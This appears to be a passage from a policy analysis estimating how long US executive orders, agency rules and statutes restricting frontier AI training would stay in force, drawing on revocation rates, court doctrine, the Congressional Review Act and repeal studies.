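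The constant hazard in step 2 puts the risk in the wrong years. For a strict AI order signed in January 2029, a hazard of 13.7% a year implies a 36% chance of revocation by January 2032, while the president who signed it is still in office. Most of the risk actually comes soon after a successor takes office. Biden made 33 of his 42 revocations in his first 100 days, and Trump revoked 67 orders in one afternoon.

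A better model assigns an order a small ongoing risk of revocation while its author is in office and a large one-time risk at each handover. Presidents do sometimes revoke their own orders. Trump revoked five of the 137 he signed from 2017 through 2019, including his first order restricting entry from several mostly Muslim countries, which he replaced within six weeks of signing it, after courts had blocked it.

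The risk that an order is revoked at a handover is the chance that the other party wins multiplied by the chance that its president then revokes the order. If each party has an even chance of winning in November 2032, and a president from the other party has a 79% chance of revoking a strict order, the order has about a 60% chance of lasting beyond the spring of 2033. If the chance of revocation is 44% instead, the order's chance of lasting rises to 78%. Either way, it would almost certainly last through 2032 unless a court struck it down or the president who issued it abandoned it.

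Even long-standing orders can be revoked. On January 21, 2025, Trump revoked Lyndon Johnson's Order 11246, which had required federal contractors to provide equal employment opportunity since 1965. The order had remained in force through six Republican presidencies, including Trump's first.

### Three AI orders at two handovers

Biden inherited two AI orders from Trump and revoked neither. Order 13859, from February 2019, directed agencies to promote AI research, and Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI. Their survival is weak evidence that AI policy is unusually stable. If each order had the same 31% chance of being revoked as Trump's other orders did under Biden, both would have survived about 48% of the time.

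Order 14110 lasted 448 days. Biden signed it in October 2023, well after his first 100 days, so the closest comparison is his other orders from after that period, 30% of which Trump revoked on his first day. In the autumn of 2024, 30% would have been a better forecast than 11%, but the most useful evidence was that Republicans had promised in their platform that summer to repeal the order by name. Once a nominee has committed to revoking a particular order, its revocation depends almost entirely on whether that nominee wins.

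One revocation among three orders is too small a sample to tell us much about the revocation rate, but the orders' contents are more informative. The two that were not revoked gave federal agencies instructions that the other party could accept, while the revoked order imposed duties on companies. A stringent frontier rule would impose heavier duties on the same companies.

### Revoking takes one signature, restoring takes a statute

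A president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, without finding new legal authority or waiting for anyone to comply. Issuing an order that binds private companies is much harder, because the president's lawyers have to find a statute that covers AI training, and the companies can challenge the lawyers' reading of it in court.

*The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018) explains that Obama could raise the minimum wage for federal contractors by executive order, because the government chooses the terms on which it buys, but only Congress could raise it for everybody. Biden raised the contractors' minimum again in April 2021, and Trump revoked that order in March 2025. An AI order that set conditions on companies selling to the government would rely on similar authority, while one that applied to every developer would need stronger statutory authority.

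Where presidents clearly have the authority, they can reverse a policy in either direction with equal ease. Reagan barred foreign aid to organizations that provide abortions abroad. Since then, Clinton, Obama and Biden have each lifted the ban, and George W. Bush and Trump have each restored it, because the president controls how agencies distribute that money. The president's authority over a private company's training run is much less settled, so rules on training would be easier to remove than to impose.

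Presidents can revoke an executive order faster than they can put one into force. Biden was in office for four years but got about one year of reporting under Order 14110. If the presidency alternated every four years between a supporter of strict limits who needed a year to put them in force and an opponent who revoked them at once, the limits would apply for three years in every eight. A modeler who assumed they applied half the time would overstate the delay by a third.

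If an agency has already turned an executive order into a final rule, revoking the order does not cancel the rule, which takes longer to repeal. Trump spent years of his first term trying to end an Obama program that shielded immigrants brought to the country as children, and Lowande and Poznansky count it among the executive actions that outlasted a hostile successor. A strict AI order would therefore last longest if an agency had written the order's limits into regulation before the next inauguration.

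## Could an agency impose frontier AI rules under existing law, and would the rules survive?

An agency can write a president's AI policy into regulation only if a statute gives it power over the subject. Existing statutes would let agencies demand reports on training runs and keep foreign nationals away from a model. None clearly lets an agency license, cap or forbid a training run by Americans in the United States. An agency that tried would probably lose in court, though its rule might be in force for months first. Even a rule that the courts upheld could be undone after a change of president, and how soon would depend partly on the month the agency finished it.

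### How long a rule takes

Before an agency publishes a proposal, it has to collect evidence, draft the text and estimate costs and benefits. If the rule is significant, the White House then reviews the proposal, which takes up to 90 days and sometimes longer. If the agency changes the rule in response to comments in ways that readers of the proposal could not have foreseen, it has to publish a new proposal. The White House also reviews the final version of a significant rule. A major rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication.

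A fast schedule might allow six months for drafting, three for the first review, two for comments, six for answering them, three for the second review and two for the final wait. That makes 22 months, so a rule begun on January 20, 2029, would take effect in November 2030. Many rules take longer. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in 2009 that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. A rule that took four years from January 2029 would be finished just as the next presidential term began.

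An agency can skip proposing a rule and taking comments if it has "good cause," such as an emergency, but courts read this exception narrowly. Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary rulemaking procedure and from most ordinary court review. This allowed the Commerce Department to impose its June 2026 directive on Anthropic overnight and to withdraw it just as easily.

### What the existing powers could reach

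No comprehensive federal law governs AI, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. An agency would have to rely on older statutes, and four are the most likely candidates.

| Statute | What it could reach | What it does not clearly reach | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Reports on training runs; priority for government orders | A license for training | Until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
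| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Exports of chips and model weights; foreign nationals' access to models | A domestic run without foreign staff | Yes, with no expiry date |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Dealings in property with a foreign interest, in an emergency with a mainly foreign source | A danger that arises at home | Yes, but each emergency needs yearly renewal |
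| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Deceptive safety claims; practices that injure consumers | Training or internal use that injures no consumer | Yes |

Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the Defense Production Act also lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them first. This requirement could slow a training run as a side effect. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for a large amount of computing, a laboratory would have to fill it before doing its own research.

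Title I also covers the distribution of scarce goods in the civilian market, which could include chips. To use that power, the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. These conditions suit a president who wants more computing for the military, but they are an awkward basis for an order to stop a company from using chips it already owns. The original act also let presidents requisition property and set prices, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

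The act's main remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and a lapse as recently as October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably keep ordering under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress extended the powers to September 30, 2026, in a defense bill (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 3 extended them again (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026), this time to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

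The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short funding extension, into January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes. That bill could also extend the Defense Production Act. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies. An AI reporting rule issued under the act would lose its legal basis whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

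The Export Control Reform Act is more durable because Congress made it permanent, and it is the only one of the four that the government has used to restrict a frontier model. Its weakness as a basis for limiting training is that it regulates exports, including "deemed exports" to a laboratory's foreign staff, rather than training itself. A laboratory could keep training with citizens and permanent residents, though replacing many foreign engineers might take months.

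Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president can then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest." That might cover a laboratory with foreign shareholders. The foreign-threat requirement is a bigger obstacle, because an order against Chinese theft of model weights would fit the statute much better than an order against an American company whose own model had escaped its control. Biden used these powers more narrowly in Order 14110, which directed Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

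The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC has ordered companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021. However, a training run still under way has seldom injured any consumer, so the commission could more easily punish a release than prevent a run. Writing a general rule against an unfair practice also takes longer than ordinary rulemaking, because Congress required extra notices and hearings in 1975.

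FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors, so the investigation seems more likely to end in penalties for past conduct than in limits on training.

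### Why agencies find it harder to stretch old statutes

For 40 years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute best means. If the Defense Production Act were equally open to two readings, one of which allowed a cap on training compute, courts would once have accepted an agency's choice between them. A judge may now reject that choice, as an appeals court rejected an agency's reading of a statute when it struck down federal net neutrality rules in January 2025.

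The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court has demanded clear authorization from Congress, rather than a broad phrase in an old law, when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. In January 2022, it blocked a federal rule requiring vaccination or testing for about 84 million workers. Later that year, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal toward other sources. A licensing requirement for training frontier models would have obvious economic significance, and in the more than 75 years since the Defense Production Act passed, no president has used it to license research.

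The U.S. Supreme Court considered how these principles apply to emergency powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the 1977 emergency act, which allows a president to "regulate" importation. The Court ruled against him, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the act lists many powers but never mentions tariffs, and that no earlier president had read it to allow them.

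The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it, while Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Only the first three endorsed the view that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has not settled whether the doctrine strictly requires clear language or is just one aid to interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) judges that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous." Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

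A president could therefore defend an AI limit as a national security measure and have some hope of avoiding the doctrine. Avoiding the doctrine would not save a weak reading of the statute, since three justices rejected the tariffs without using it. The result would depend on the statute's wording. The emergency act includes the word "prohibit," so a ban on certain dealings with foreign investors or customers would have better support than the tariffs did. None of the four statutes mentions a permit for domestic research.

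A measure can have effects before a court strikes it down. Trump's first emergency tariffs took effect in February 2025, and a trade court ruled against them that May. They stayed in force during the appeals, and the government collected more than $200 billion before the Supreme Court ruled, according to The Regulatory Review. The vaccination rule lasted only about ten weeks, from November 2021 to January 2022. An unlawful limit on training could likewise bind for between a few weeks and a year. Unlike importers, who could seek refunds, a laboratory could not recover the lost months of training.

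A rule that survives its first lawsuits can still be challenged years later. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (July 2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The usual deadline for suing over a federal rule is six years, and the Supreme Court held that this period begins when the rule first injures the person suing, not when the agency publishes it. A company founded in 2035 and first injured that year by a 2030 AI rule could therefore sue as late as 2041, and could often choose a court where it expected sympathetic judges.

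### Why agencies also find it harder to reverse themselves

Under *Chevron*, an agency could change its reading of an unclear statute when a new administration took office, and courts would often accept both readings. *Loper Bright* limits this. If a court decides that the best reading of a statute allows an AI rule, a later administration cannot repeal the rule by claiming that the statute forbids it. If a court decides that the statute does not allow the rule, no later administration can bring it back without a new law.

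This protects a rule against only one kind of repeal. Most statutes leave some choices to an agency's judgment, and *Loper Bright* preserves that discretion. An agency with discretion to set a compute threshold could raise it for policy reasons if it explained why. In 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained why it dropped both. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked lawsuits over the first Trump administration's regulatory actions and found that agencies lost or backed down in more than three quarters of them. That figure overstates the risk to repeals in general because opponents tend to sue over the weakest ones, but it shows that repeal by regulation can fail.

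*Loper Bright* can also help a hostile administration repeal rules. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to look for rules that conflicted with any of ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to repeal them without public comment where they could claim good cause. That July, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, arguing partly that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate them for that reason. If courts accept this kind of argument, agencies cannot later undo the reversal on their own. An agency that based an AI rule on a strained reading of an old statute could later use the same argument to repeal it.

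Independent commissions used to slow policy reversals too, because their members served fixed terms and a new president had to wait for vacancies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected her predecessors. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

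On the same day, the Court kept the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition." A new AI commission would have no such tradition. If Congress gave one the power to license training runs, a president elected on a promise to end licensing could probably replace its members on the first day in office. The commission would still have to repeal its regulations through rulemaking, but it could stop enforcing them much sooner.

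### How Congress can cancel a recent rule

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority with the president's signature. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers, and members then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution against it. In the Senate, 30 members can force the resolution out of committee, and debate lasts at most ten hours. Senators have 60 days of session to use this fast procedure, after which a resolution needs the same 60 votes as other bills.

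A rule that reaches Congress too late in the year for that period to run out gets a second review. The review period restarts on the fifteenth working day of the next session, even if voters have elected a new Congress and president. Congress first used the act successfully in 2001 and has used it mostly when the presidency has changed parties.

| Handover | Rules Congress cancelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
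| Clinton to Bush, 2001 | 1 | Protection against repetitive strain injuries at work |
| Bush to Obama, 2009 | 0 | None |
| Obama to Trump, 2017 | 15, and one more in 2018 | Limits on coal mining near streams |
| Trump to Biden, 2021 | 3 | A rollback of limits on methane leaks |
| Biden to Trump, 2025 | 16 by the end of June, and several more later | Tax reporting by some cryptocurrency platforms |

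At each of these handovers, the new president's party held both chambers. That does not guarantee cancellations. Congress cancelled no rules in 2009, and Senate floor time limits how many a majority can reach. A strict AI rule would probably be a priority because the affected companies could spend heavily to get it cancelled. The act can also restore limits, as it did for methane when Congress cancelled Trump's rollback. If an agency repealed an AI rule in the last months of a presidency, Congress could cancel that repeal in the same way.

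An agency cannot avoid the act by issuing its policy as guidance. In 2018 Congress cancelled a 2013 consumer protection bulletin on car loans. The agency had never submitted the bulletin, so Congress's time limit for cancelling it had never begun. The 2025 total includes permissions for California to set its own vehicle emission standards, which the Government Accountability Office had concluded were not rules. The Senate majority voted on them anyway. However, the act excludes rules that apply only to particular named parties, so it probably would not have covered the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

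Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has defined "substantially the same form," the phrase that limits what an agency may reissue after Congress cancels a rule. In 2017, Congress cancelled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose payments to foreign governments. A separate statute still required such a rule, so the commission issued a weaker version in December 2020. An agency with a statutory duty to regulate can therefore try again, but it has to guess how different the new rule must be.

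### A rule finished in March 2032 and one finished in October

Suppose a president who took office in January 2029 wants a limit on training runs, and a president of the other party takes office on January 20, 2033, with a majority in both chambers of Congress. The agency can finish the rule on March 31 or October 31, 2032. It takes effect 60 days later either way.

1. If the agency finishes in March, the rule takes effect at the end of May. In 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024, the date after which rules got a second review fell between mid-May and late August. A March rule would therefore very likely be safe from the new Congress's fast procedure.
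2. The new administration has to repeal it through rulemaking. If this takes one year, the rule lasts about 20 months. Trump's first administration needed 29 months to repeal Obama's main climate rule for power plants, and at that pace the March rule would last about three years. The Supreme Court had already suspended the climate rule, however, so the administration had less reason to hurry.
3. If the agency finishes in October, the rule takes effect at the end of December. The new Congress can start work on cancelling it around the beginning of February 2033. If the president signs a resolution at the end of April, the rule has lasted four months.

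On these assumptions, finishing the rule seven months later shortens enforcement by 16 to 32 months. If the White House changes party again in January 2037, the agency could bring back the March rule through a new rulemaking, but it would need a new statute to bring back the October rule in substantially the same form.

If the outgoing president's party kept either chamber, it could block the resolution, and the October rule, like the March rule, would last until the agency repealed it. If the agency did not finish until December 2032, the rule would not yet be in effect on inauguration day, and the new president could immediately order a delay. Delaying a rule already in force is harder. In 2017, a federal court in California held that the Interior Department could not simply postpone the compliance dates of a methane rule that had already taken effect.

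The March rule might not slow companies for the whole time it was in force. Those that expected the new administration to repeal it might risk a violation, and officials could decline to enforce it. A modeler should treat the 20 months to three years as how long the rule stays on the books, and assign a lower probability to it constraining training once the new president takes office.

### What a new statute would have to say

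Rules on frontier training would last only if Congress named that activity in a statute. A law that expressly allowed an agency to license, delay or forbid training and internal use above a stated size would satisfy both *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. It would also need to give the agency explicit discretion over details that change quickly, such as the compute threshold, because courts respect a clear grant of discretion. If Congress set the threshold itself, it would be harder to challenge but might soon be out of date. Some pending bills would grant new powers over frontier models, but few would let an agency control training.

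A statute saying an agency "shall" regulate AI would protect rules much better than one saying it "may," which would let the agency decide to stop. Under "shall," the agency would have to replace any rule it repealed, and someone with a sufficient stake could sue if it did not. Congress went further in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which automatically banned the burial of certain wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines. A similar clause for AI could cap training compute by default whenever no valid rule was in force, so that a hostile administration would gain nothing by repealing one.

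Congress can also forbid an agency to weaken a standard. The Energy Department, for example, may tighten efficiency standards for household appliances such as refrigerators but generally may not relax them. A later Congress can still cancel such standards, as it did in 2025 when it used the Congressional Review Act against efficiency rules for some commercial refrigerators and gas water heaters. An AI statute could exempt its rules from that act, as Congress did for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, or require the agency to finish them at least a year before a presidential election.

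To limit the effect of *Corner Post*, the statute could require companies to sue within 60 days of a rule's publication and in a single appeals court, as the Clean Air Act does for national rules. It should also have no expiry date, because an AI rule would otherwise be at risk whenever the statute came close to lapsing, as the Defense Production Act repeatedly has.

After *Slaughter*, it is harder for Congress to protect regulators from being fired by the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. If a five-member commission needed three votes to adopt a limit and four to weaken it, and the law capped each party at three seats, a new president would need at least one vote from the other party to weaken the limit. The president could fire members who refused, but would still need four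 votes. A quorum requirement is riskier for supporters of strict rules, because a president could stop the commission from working by leaving seats vacant.

None of this would make officials enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to act against a violator. Congress could let state attorneys general sue laboratories that trained without a license, so that enforcement did not depend entirely on the president's appointees. Private citizens would have more trouble suing, since federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, and few people could show one from a training run that had not yet harmed them.

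## How long do federal statutes last once they are passed?

Congress rarely repeals a major statute outright, so a strict AI law signed in 2029 would probably still be on the books in 2039. But it might no longer restrain anybody, because a hostile Congress or president can cut a law's funding, remove its penalties or ignore violations without repealing it. Published studies imply that laws end at annual rates from about 1% to about 4%. These estimates differ mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as an ending.

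### What counts as an ending

The strictest definition of reversal is the repeal of a major law. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. To calculate a survival rate, we also need the number of laws that Congress could have repealed. The political scientist David Mayhew's standard list has 267 important laws for 1946 to 1990, about 12 per Congress, which suggests one major repeal for every nine major laws. If all those repeals came within ten years of enactment, the hazard rate in that decade would be about 1.1% a year. The two lists cover different periods and use different standards of importance, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

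Ragusa had earlier used a much looser definition. He followed landmark laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and counted a law as repealed once Congress formally repealed any of its provisions. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he applied his model to the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law, which he guessed had about 1,300 provisions. He put the chance of some repeal in the next Congress at 52% if Republicans won only the House in the 2010 elections. Republicans did win only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax reporting requirement that he had named as a likely target. By his definition, the Affordable Care Act was repealed 13 months after it became law, although most of it remains in force.

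Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amends significant laws. Amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so an AI statute would not count as durable by their measure if Congress tightened its limits. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked federal programs instead of laws, and distinguished programs that Congress ended from those it restructured. They found that both were common, as were significant changes in funding.

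The highest rate comes from a study of agencies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, identified 426 agencies the government had created since 1946, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the 251 endings give a hazard of 3.8% a year.

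Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and functions, even if another agency took over some of its work. By that definition, the Interstate Commerce Commission ended in 1995, although a new board inherited its remaining duties. In an older study, Herbert Kaufman counted only 27 endings among 421 agencies, partly because he left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Libgober (2020) considers such questions of definition the main difficulty in the debate.

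For an AI timeline, the event that matters is the day a limit on training stops binding, and none of these definitions matches it. If Congress replaced an AI licensing office with a renamed one in another department, with some extra duties but the same power over training, Lewis would count an ending even though laboratories faced the same limits. If the office stayed open but approved every application, the law would look durable in all of these studies, although it would no longer slow anyone.

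A law's survival rate can overstate its effect, because a policy that fails once may pass later. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* compares state referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by at most 2.5 percentage points. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, but so were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Passing a measure therefore raised the chance that the policy was in place by about 40 percentage points, half of what the survival figure alone suggests. These were state votes, and a federal AI limit matters over years instead of a century, so forecasters can borrow only the method of comparing the world with the law to the world in which Congress might still pass it later.

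### What predicts survival

Partisan change in Congress is the most consistent predictor that a program will be cut or ended. Berry and colleagues argue that a Congress is most likely to cut or end an inherited program when its partisan makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that created it. Lewis found that an agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and about twice as high under unified government as under divided government. He put the combined increase at 236% when control passed completely from one party to the other. Multiplying his estimates, as one must in a Cox model, gives a nearly fivefold increase.

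Unified government matters less for repealing statutes than for ending agencies. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, calls it only a weak predictor of repeal, probably because most repeals still need 60 votes in the Senate, whereas a president can end some agencies without Congress. He and Birkhead found that repeal depends more on whether the majority party is united and has recently returned to power after a long time in the minority, with a backlog of laws it wants to undo. Republicans met both conditions in 1995. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208%. Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

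Frequent changes in House control are mildly good news for the durability of an AI law. Voters switched control of the House in 2006, 2010, 2018, 2022 and 2026, so neither party is likely to spend long enough in the minority to build up a backlog of laws to repeal like the one Republicans had in 1995. In 2017, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers and had voted more than fifty times to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but they still failed to repeal most of it, as Ragusa and Birkhead recount in *Congress in Reverse*.

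A statute's risk of repeal also depends on its age. In Ragusa's study of landmark laws, the risk rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily, as interest groups and voters came to depend on each law. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predict a similar rise and fall for agencies, because politicians need time to learn whether an agency is worth keeping. Old laws can still be repealed. Among the repeals of the 1990s that Ragusa cites, the national speed limit had lasted 21 years, the main federal welfare program 61, and the Glass-Steagall banking law 66. But an AI statute signed in 2029 would face its greatest risk around 2039, whereas a strict executive order signed on the same day would face it in early 2033. For a forecaster who expects the milestone in the early 2030s, the statute's peak risk comes too late to matter much.

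The evidence is less clear on whether a broad coalition protects a law. Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend laws passed under divided government, or when the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. They argue that a unified coalition can write its preferences into a law more firmly. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, though only when he followed them for long enough. Both findings can be true, since a compromise may invite frequent adjustment without giving either party a reason to repeal it. An AI statute from the Congress of 2027 and 2028 would be a compromise of this kind. Large bipartisan majorities do not guarantee that a law will last. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act with such majorities in 1988 and repealed it the following year, according to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*. Many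 older Americans had objected to paying a new surtax for its benefits.

That episode points to a weakness in using past statutes as a base rate for AI. Ragusa explains that repeal is hard when a law gives large benefits to an organized group and spreads its costs over everyone else, since the group will fight to keep it. A limit on training would instead put its costs on a few rich companies, and if it worked, the people it protected from accidents would not know they had benefited. Some licensed laboratories might defend the law because it kept out competitors, but no one would lose a monthly check if Congress repealed it. Tax laws and war measures, which also impose costs, are among the laws that Congress repeals most readily.

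The 1.1% rate is therefore probably too low for a strict AI law. Laws that provoked a national repeal campaign are another reference class. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major domestic repeal drives since 1900, which targeted Prohibition, a labor law provision that lets states restrict union membership requirements, and the Affordable Care Act. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded, almost 14 years after the ban took effect. A one-in-three chance of repeal over 14 years is a hazard of about 3% a year. This estimate rests on only three cases, and Prohibition was a constitutional amendment, which is harder to repeal than a statute. The sample also omits laws that Congress repealed before a long campaign could form, as in 1989. Even so, 3% a year means an 11% chance of repeal over a presidential term, far below the 44% to 79% for contested executive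 orders.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold normally protects an existing statute, but if a law has a sunset clause, which makes it expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, opponents can use the same threshold to block renewal. Suppose a law needs renewal every three years and has an 85% chance each time. It would have a 61% chance of surviving three renewals, while a permanent law with a hazard of 3% a year would have a 76% chance of lasting those nine years.

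### Weakening a statute without repealing it

Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, observes that Congress may underfund or defund a program after creating it. This is easier than repeal because most agencies need new money every year. A law's supporters have to win a funding vote each time, so annual funding works like a sunset clause on enforcement, even when the law is permanent.

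When an agency is short of staff, the effect on a law depends on what the law says happens if the agency does not act. If a laboratory may not train a model without a permit, an office with too few reviewers delays every application, and one whose senior posts are vacant may be unable to approve any. The shortage would make such a law stricter until companies persuaded Congress or a court to step in. If a laboratory may proceed unless the office objects within 30 days, the same shortage lets every training run go ahead. Two bills with identical safety standards could therefore have opposite effects under a hostile president, so a forecaster should check what each allows when the agency does nothing before estimating how long its limits would bind.

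Congress can also weaken a law by cutting its penalties. The Senate can change taxes and spending by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Republicans used it in December 2017 to cut the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without insurance to zero, a few months after they had failed to repeal the law. Early in 2025, Ragusa gave Biden's Inflation Reduction Act a good chance of surviving in some form. That July, Congress used reconciliation to end or shorten many of the law's clean energy tax credits but left other parts of it in place. Fines for breaking a permit requirement for AI training would be easier to cut this way than the requirement itself, which would be hard to repeal because reconciliation excludes provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental.

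A president can act faster by not enforcing the law. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. Both parties supported the law by large margins, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on January 17, 2025. Trump took office three days later, told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and extended the pause through the rest of the year. A new president could likewise stop enforcing an AI statute on inauguration day. Companies would still be at risk, because the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a laboratory that trained without a permit under one president could be sued under the next.

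A law can also weaken if Congress doesn't update it. Suppose a statute requires a permit for any training run above 10^26 operations, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2.8 each year. A model that needs 10^27 operations when the law passes would need only 10^26 a little over two years later, and anyone could then train it without a permit. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would still cross the threshold, so the law would continue to apply to the leading companies even though it no longer restricted the capability that had worried Congress.

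Lawsuits can remove part of a statute and leave the rest in force. The Affordable Care Act originally pressed every state to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, but in 2012 the Supreme Court made expansion optional. Ten states had still not expanded it in February 2024, according to Mayhew and Yan, who write that a congressional enactment may be "just a first draft." An AI law that explicitly covered training would avoid most disputes about agency power. Laboratories could still challenge it on constitutional grounds, for example by arguing that limits on creating a model restrict speech, and a judge could suspend the limits while the case continued.

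### Orders, rules and statutes compared

The figures below show how long each instrument stays in legal force. The figures for statutes are rough calculations from the repeal studies, and those for rules are based on the example of a hostile president who takes office in January 2033 with a majority in both chambers. An instrument may slow training runs for less time than it stays in force.

| | Executive order | Agency rule | Statute |
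|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | The president, by signature | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress and the president, by simple majority, if the rule is recent; a court | Congress and the president, usually with 60 senators; a court, on constitutional grounds |
| Typical rate of ending | 11% over the next presidential term, or 2.9% a year | No comparable rate; Congress cancelled from none to more than 16 rules at each recent change of party | About 1% a year in the first decade |
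| If the other party strongly opposes it | 44% to 79% over the next term | Lasts about four months if finished in October 2032, and 20 months to three years if finished in March 2032 | About 3% a year, or 11% over a term |
| Time of greatest risk | The first 100 days after a change of party | The first months of a new Congress for a recent rule; the next few years for an older one | About ten years after enactment, or any expiry date |
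| Main way to weaken it without ending it | Agencies stop carrying it out | Officials decline to enforce it | Congress cuts funding or penalties, or the president declines to enforce it |

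## What did repeated reversals do to stem cell research and broadband?

American stem cell scientists fell well behind the rest of the world for about three years after George W. Bush limited federal funding in 2001, then mostly caught up while the limit was still in force. Reversals of net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, had no clear effect on broadband investment, although some economists find a large one. Unlike survival rates, which measure only how long a contested policy lasts, these two histories also show how much it slowed a technology in the meantime.

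### Stem cell funding since 2000

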